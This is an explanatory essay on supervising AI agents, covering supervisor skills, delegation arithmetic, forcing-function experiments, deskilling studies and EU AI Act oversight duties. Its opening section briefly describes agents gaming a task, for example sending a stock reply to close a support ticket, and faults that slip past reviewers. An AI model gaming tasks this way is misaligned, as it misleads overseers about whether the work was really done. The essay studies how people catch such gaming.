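AI reviewers can do some of a supervisor's reading, but a person still has to say what the work is for and decide which doubts are worth pursuing. This takes several abilities, and someone can have one without another. In the experiment with planted faults, for example, some programmers ran the right test and then misread the result.

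### Six abilities

| Ability | At the support desk | What supports its importance |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the purpose | Saying that customers should have their problems solved | Experiments: agents finish far fewer tasks when the goal is unclear |
| Foreseeing a shortcut | Realising that the agent could send a stock reply and close the ticket | Experiments: naming a loophole in the prompt usually reduces gaming |
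| Devising a test that exposes the shortcut | Choosing a ticket that mentions a double charge in its last line | Records of how people checked programs in one experiment |
| Reading the result correctly | Noticing that the agent's reply ignores the charge | The same records |
| Judging one's own certainty | Knowing whether "it looks fine" rests on a check or an impression | Experiments show that people do this badly, with weak evidence that doing it well helps |
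| Deciding when to check | Checking every refund but few password resets | Arithmetic and opinion |

The experiments behind the first two rows varied the instructions but not the people who wrote them. They show how much an agent's work improves when the instructions state a clear purpose or name a loophole, but not how many supervisors could write such instructions.

The records Dissanayake and colleagues collected suggest that the third ability is harder than the fourth, at least for short programs. Most participants who left a silent defect in place had never produced evidence of it.

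The evidence on the last ability is thin. In the interviews before the experiment, people said they checked less when they were in a hurry or little was at stake. Interviews can't show whether these choices were sensible.

### How much time does delegation save?

Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the University of Pennsylvania, offers a way to decide in One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower* (2026), an essay for his newsletter. He uses three variables: the time H that a person would need to do the task, the probability p that the AI's output is good enough, and the time A that it takes to request, wait for and evaluate the output. If the person does the task by hand whenever the AI fails, the average saving is

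pH − A.

Mollick takes his numbers from GDPval, an OpenAI study that compared AI models with experienced professionals. The tasks took the professionals seven hours on average, and checking an output took an hour. Other experts judged that GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced, tied or beat the professionals 72 percent of the time. Mollick calculates that delegating would save three hours per task. Saving seven hours 72 percent of the time averages about five hours per task, and checking reduces that to four, so his figure works if writing the prompt and waiting take another hour. With those two hours spent on each task, delegation saves time on average as long as the AI succeeds more than 29 percent of the time.

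The 72 percent is only a rough estimate of p, because an output can be good enough even if it is worse than a professional's, and one that matches a professional's can still have a fault that matters.

A bigger problem is that the formula assumes the supervisor can always tell good work from bad. Reviewers in several experiments accepted about half of the wrong outputs. The table applies that rate to 100 of these tasks, which would take 700 hours to do by hand.

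| | Supervisor catches every failure | Supervisor catches half |
|---|---|---|
| Requesting and checking | 200 hours | 200 hours |
| Redoing rejected work | 196 hours | 98 hours |
| Apparent saving | 304 hours | 402 hours |
| Faulty work delivered | 0 tasks | 14 tasks |

The worse supervisor appears to save more time because they redo less of the work. If each faulty delivery later takes more than seven hours to fix, the extra saving disappears. If it takes more than about 29 hours, the supervisor would have saved time by doing all 100 tasks by hand, assuming they did them correctly. A company that measures only the hours saved would therefore reward its least careful supervisors.

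### Subject knowledge or management skill?

Mollick believes many people already have the skills to work with agents, or can learn them, because these are "management 101 skills": explaining what you need, giving useful feedback and finding ways to evaluate work. He points out that many professions have a standard document for handing over work, such as an architect's statement of design intent or a film director's shot list. The good ones cover similar points, including what the work is meant to accomplish and why, how far the delegated authority goes, what "done" looks like, and what to check before reporting that the work is finished.

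Mollick's evidence is a class in which he asked students, mostly executives and professionals, to create a startup in four days. Few had ever written code. He estimates that they got about ten times further than earlier students did in a whole semester, and credits their ability to tell the AI what they wanted. This is a teacher's impression of a class with no comparison group, and better AI tools could explain the whole improvement. He also says that subject knowledge helps at every stage, since experts give better instructions and notice more mistakes, so he isn't claiming that management skill can replace it.

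An experiment with 249 people offers firmer evidence about leadership. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) had each person lead six teams of humans and six teams of AI agents running on GPT-4o. The leader and three followers had to solve a puzzle, such as diagnosing a faulty machine, and each knew something the others didn't. The leader questioned the followers by text, then divided 100 percentage points among five possible answers.

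People who led human teams well usually led AI teams well too. The correlation between the two scores was 0.67, or 0.81 after correcting for measurement error, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some of this comes from being good at the puzzles used in the tests, but the corrected correlation was still 0.69 after the researchers accounted for leaders' skill at solving them alone, their typing speed and their general reasoning ability.

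A leader one standard deviation above average solved 53 percent of the problems, compared with 10 percent for a leader one standard deviation below. Better leaders asked more questions and had more back-and-forth with their teams, but they didn't write more.

Skill at the task was the strongest single predictor of a leader's total contribution, which suggests that management skill adds to knowledge of the work but doesn't replace it. The experiment also tested only part of a supervisor's job. Leaders succeeded by drawing out and combining clues that were either useful or irrelevant, and they didn't have to catch a convincing mistake.

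The study also found that leaders who judged their own performance more accurately tended to contribute more, but the correlation was weak (0.21 with human teams and a statistically non-significant 0.16 with AI teams). Overconfident people were more willing to lead a team of AI agents. An employer who asks for volunteers to supervise agents may therefore get people who overrate their own judgement.

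Subject knowledge seems to help supervisors catch errors. More proficient programmers fixed more silent defects, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This is consistent with the argument that a client who doesn't know the subject can't recognise bad work. But general experience isn't always enough, since programming experience didn't predict who could spot a faulty assertion. A supervisor probably needs to know the particular job well enough to recognise a wrong answer, for example by knowing what a gym member should owe after a refund. A good manager who lacks this knowledge can ask someone who has it.

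### Can training or a better interface help?

A simple way to train people is to show them what they missed. After Dissanayake and colleagues did this between the two rounds of their experiment, participants fixed 51 percent of silent defects, up from 28 percent. The improvement was statistically significant for recognising and fixing a fault, but not for choosing a relevant check or producing evidence of the fault. Participants' confidence didn't become a better guide to whether they had fixed a defect. In the second round, their average confidence was still 3.94 out of 5 when they had left the defect in, compared with 4.22 when they had fixed it.

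Practice or suspicion could also explain the gains. Feedback after every decision can make people more reluctant to report rare faults. Feedback should help more if it concentrates on faults people missed, including some planted on purpose.

Another approach changes the interface so that people think before they accept an answer. Researchers call this kind of design a *cognitive forcing function*. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and requiring a doctor to name an alternative before deciding on a diagnosis.

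*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested forcing functions by asking participants to look at a picture of a meal, choose which ingredient to replace to reduce its carbohydrates, and pick a substitute. A simulated AI gave suggestions with explanations, and it identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion straight away. Others first had to complete a forcing step, such as making their own choice or waiting. The researchers analysed 199 people's answers and found no significant differences between the forcing designs, so the results combine them.

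| | No AI | Suggestion shown straight away | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing functions reduced the share of people who followed wrong advice by 16 percentage points. The effect was 0.36 standard deviations (Cohen's d), usually considered small to moderate. The rise in correct answers was larger, at 0.66. But people with no AI still did much better on these questions, so forcing people to think removed only part of the harm from bad advice.

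Participants also found the system more complex with forcing functions, rating its complexity 2.95 out of 5 instead of 2.64, though they didn't find the task harder or trust the AI significantly less. Overall accuracy barely changed. Since a quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, the averages imply that forcing reduced correct answers from about 72 to 67 percent when the advice was good. That estimate comes from rounded figures and may be noise. If the drop is real, forcing functions could lower overall accuracy when the AI is rarely wrong, and would then be worthwhile only where missing an error does much more harm than rejecting a correct answer.

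People who enjoy thinking hard may gain more from forcing functions than others do. When the advice was wrong, the functions raised the share of these people who got both the ingredient and its substitute right from 2 to 11 percent. Among the rest, the share rose from 3 to 6 percent, which was not statistically significant. Both groups improved at choosing the ingredient alone.

A supervisor can't write their own version of a large program before looking at an agent's, but they can write down the right answer to one awkward case before running it. Someone testing the gym's billing program would note that a £40 charge and a £40 refund should leave nothing to pay. A result of £40 would then be hard to mistake for a correct one. Writing down the answer takes less than a minute, though the food experiment didn't test this use of the idea.

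### Bainbridge's irony

If supervisors need to know the subject, they also need a way to learn it and keep their knowledge fresh. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation takes away the practice they need for this. She was writing about industrial processes, in which an operator watches a machine and takes over if it goes wrong.

Bainbridge argues that designers automate whatever they can, leaving operators to monitor the machine and do the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate. To take over, an operator needs to be able to control the process by hand and diagnose what has gone wrong. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one keeps overshooting. But these skills fade without use. In a passage quoted by Inner Airmanship (2018), an aviation website, Bainbridge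 warns that even an expert who only watches the machine may in time become "an inexperienced one". Operators usually have to take over when something unusual has happened, so they need more skill than they did before automation, even though lack of practice has left them with less.

People who supervise AI agents have a similar problem, though their work mostly requires diagnosing faults and rarely requires manual skill. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said, "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI." Experts could lose skills this way, and beginners might never acquire them. The evidence for these two risks comes from different kinds of study.

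### Do experts lose their skills?

The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, including *adenomas*, which can become cancerous. AI systems can highlight possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 percent of 648 afterwards. Given the margin of error, this six-point drop could be as small as 1.6 points or as large as 10.5.

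The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so differences between the patients in the two periods could explain some of the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also cautioned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted the procedures in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

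| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After they lost access, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level, once the researchers adjusted the inexperienced doctors' results for differences between patients. So the doctors neither lost skill nor learned anything lasting from the AI.

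The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Allowing for the margin of error, the experienced Norwegian doctors' rate could have fallen to about 23 percent, nearly as large a drop as in the Polish study. These doctors also found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported better later results for doctors who had trained with AI, although they studied only six.

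Together, these studies show that a loss of skill is possible but not inevitable. The doctors in them still did the procedure themselves, with AI pointing things out. Someone who delegates a whole task gets much less practice, and colonoscopy studies can't show how quickly that person's skills would fade.

### Do beginners learn less?

The evidence for beginners is stronger, because it includes a randomised experiment. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an Anthropic study, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python package that helps a program run several jobs at once. None of the programmers had used Trio before. Half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the complete solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz without AI.

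Participants who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points, or 0.74 standard deviations. (The paper reports the gap as 17 percent, and Anthropic's own summary reports averages of 50 and 67 percent.) The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill a supervisor most needs to explain why a program fails. Participants without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them alone, and they probably learned from doing so.

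The AI didn't save participants a significant amount of time on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. But everyone with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

Results differed greatly according to how people used the assistant. The researchers watched the screen recordings and identified six patterns.

| What participants did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
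|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then delegated everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

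People who asked the AI to do their checking were the slowest and learned the least. Those who asked only about concepts took little longer than those who delegated everything, and scored 26 points higher. But the groups were tiny and participants chose their own approach, so people who already understood more may have asked better questions. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it doesn't measure what anyone would know a month later. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss of learning to be greater with agents, since people can delegate to them without thinking about what to ask.

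Other studies of learners had similar results. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with AI available on request, then without it again. Those who had asked for help did worse once it was gone, though people who were already struggling may have been more likely to ask. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers and linked their practice records to contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The results were consistent with these contests admitting people who use AI to supplement their practice and excluding those who use it to replace practice.

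Yao also points out that two programmers can produce the same work with AI but have very different skills. An employer therefore can't tell from AI-assisted work who would make a good supervisor, and would learn more by giving candidates a short task without AI.

None of this shows that AI is making whole professions less skilled. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explicitly declines to claim this, arguing that experiments can measure learning only on a small scale and that companies' usage records, which cover many people, don't show what those people learn. The evidence supports Bainbridge's argument better as a warning about how people use AI than as a prediction about everyone who uses it. A supervisor who does some of the work by hand and asks the agent to explain the rest has a better chance of staying competent, though the experiments so far have been too short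 to show how much practice is enough.

### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires some of these skills for *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mainly concerns the provider, which must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies and "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output too much. They must also be able to interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, a practitioner's guide, summarises Article 26(2) as requiring the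 deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties don't apply yet. According to *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for systems covered by Annex I, which concerns products already subject to EU safety law. Many ordinary uses of AI agents, such as writing a gym's billing software, won't count as high-risk.

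The demand for competence fits the evidence well if companies take it to mean knowing the work and not just the AI system. Someone who oversees a recruitment system should know what makes a good applicant for the job and how a good one might look bad on paper.

Some evidence also supports requiring overseers to have authority. OpenAI's testers lacked it when they had doubts about the GPT-4o update. This is only one case, but it is hard to see how an overseer could prevent harm without the power to act.

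Awareness of automation bias is a weaker safeguard. Users of coding agents who knew of a security or privacy incident were more likely than others to approve actions without close review. Participants who had just seen their own misses remained overconfident. The forcing functions reduced reliance on bad advice by changing what people had to do before they could accept it. Providers could build such steps into a system under Article 14, but the article leaves the choice of measures open.

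Training has the least specific support. The experiments, which lasted hours at most, suggest that feedback and practice can help. Neither article specifies how to test whether an overseer can catch a wrong result, so a company could send its staff on a yearly course and keep the certificates as a proxy for competence. It would learn more by planting ten realistic errors in a month's work and counting how many the overseer finds.
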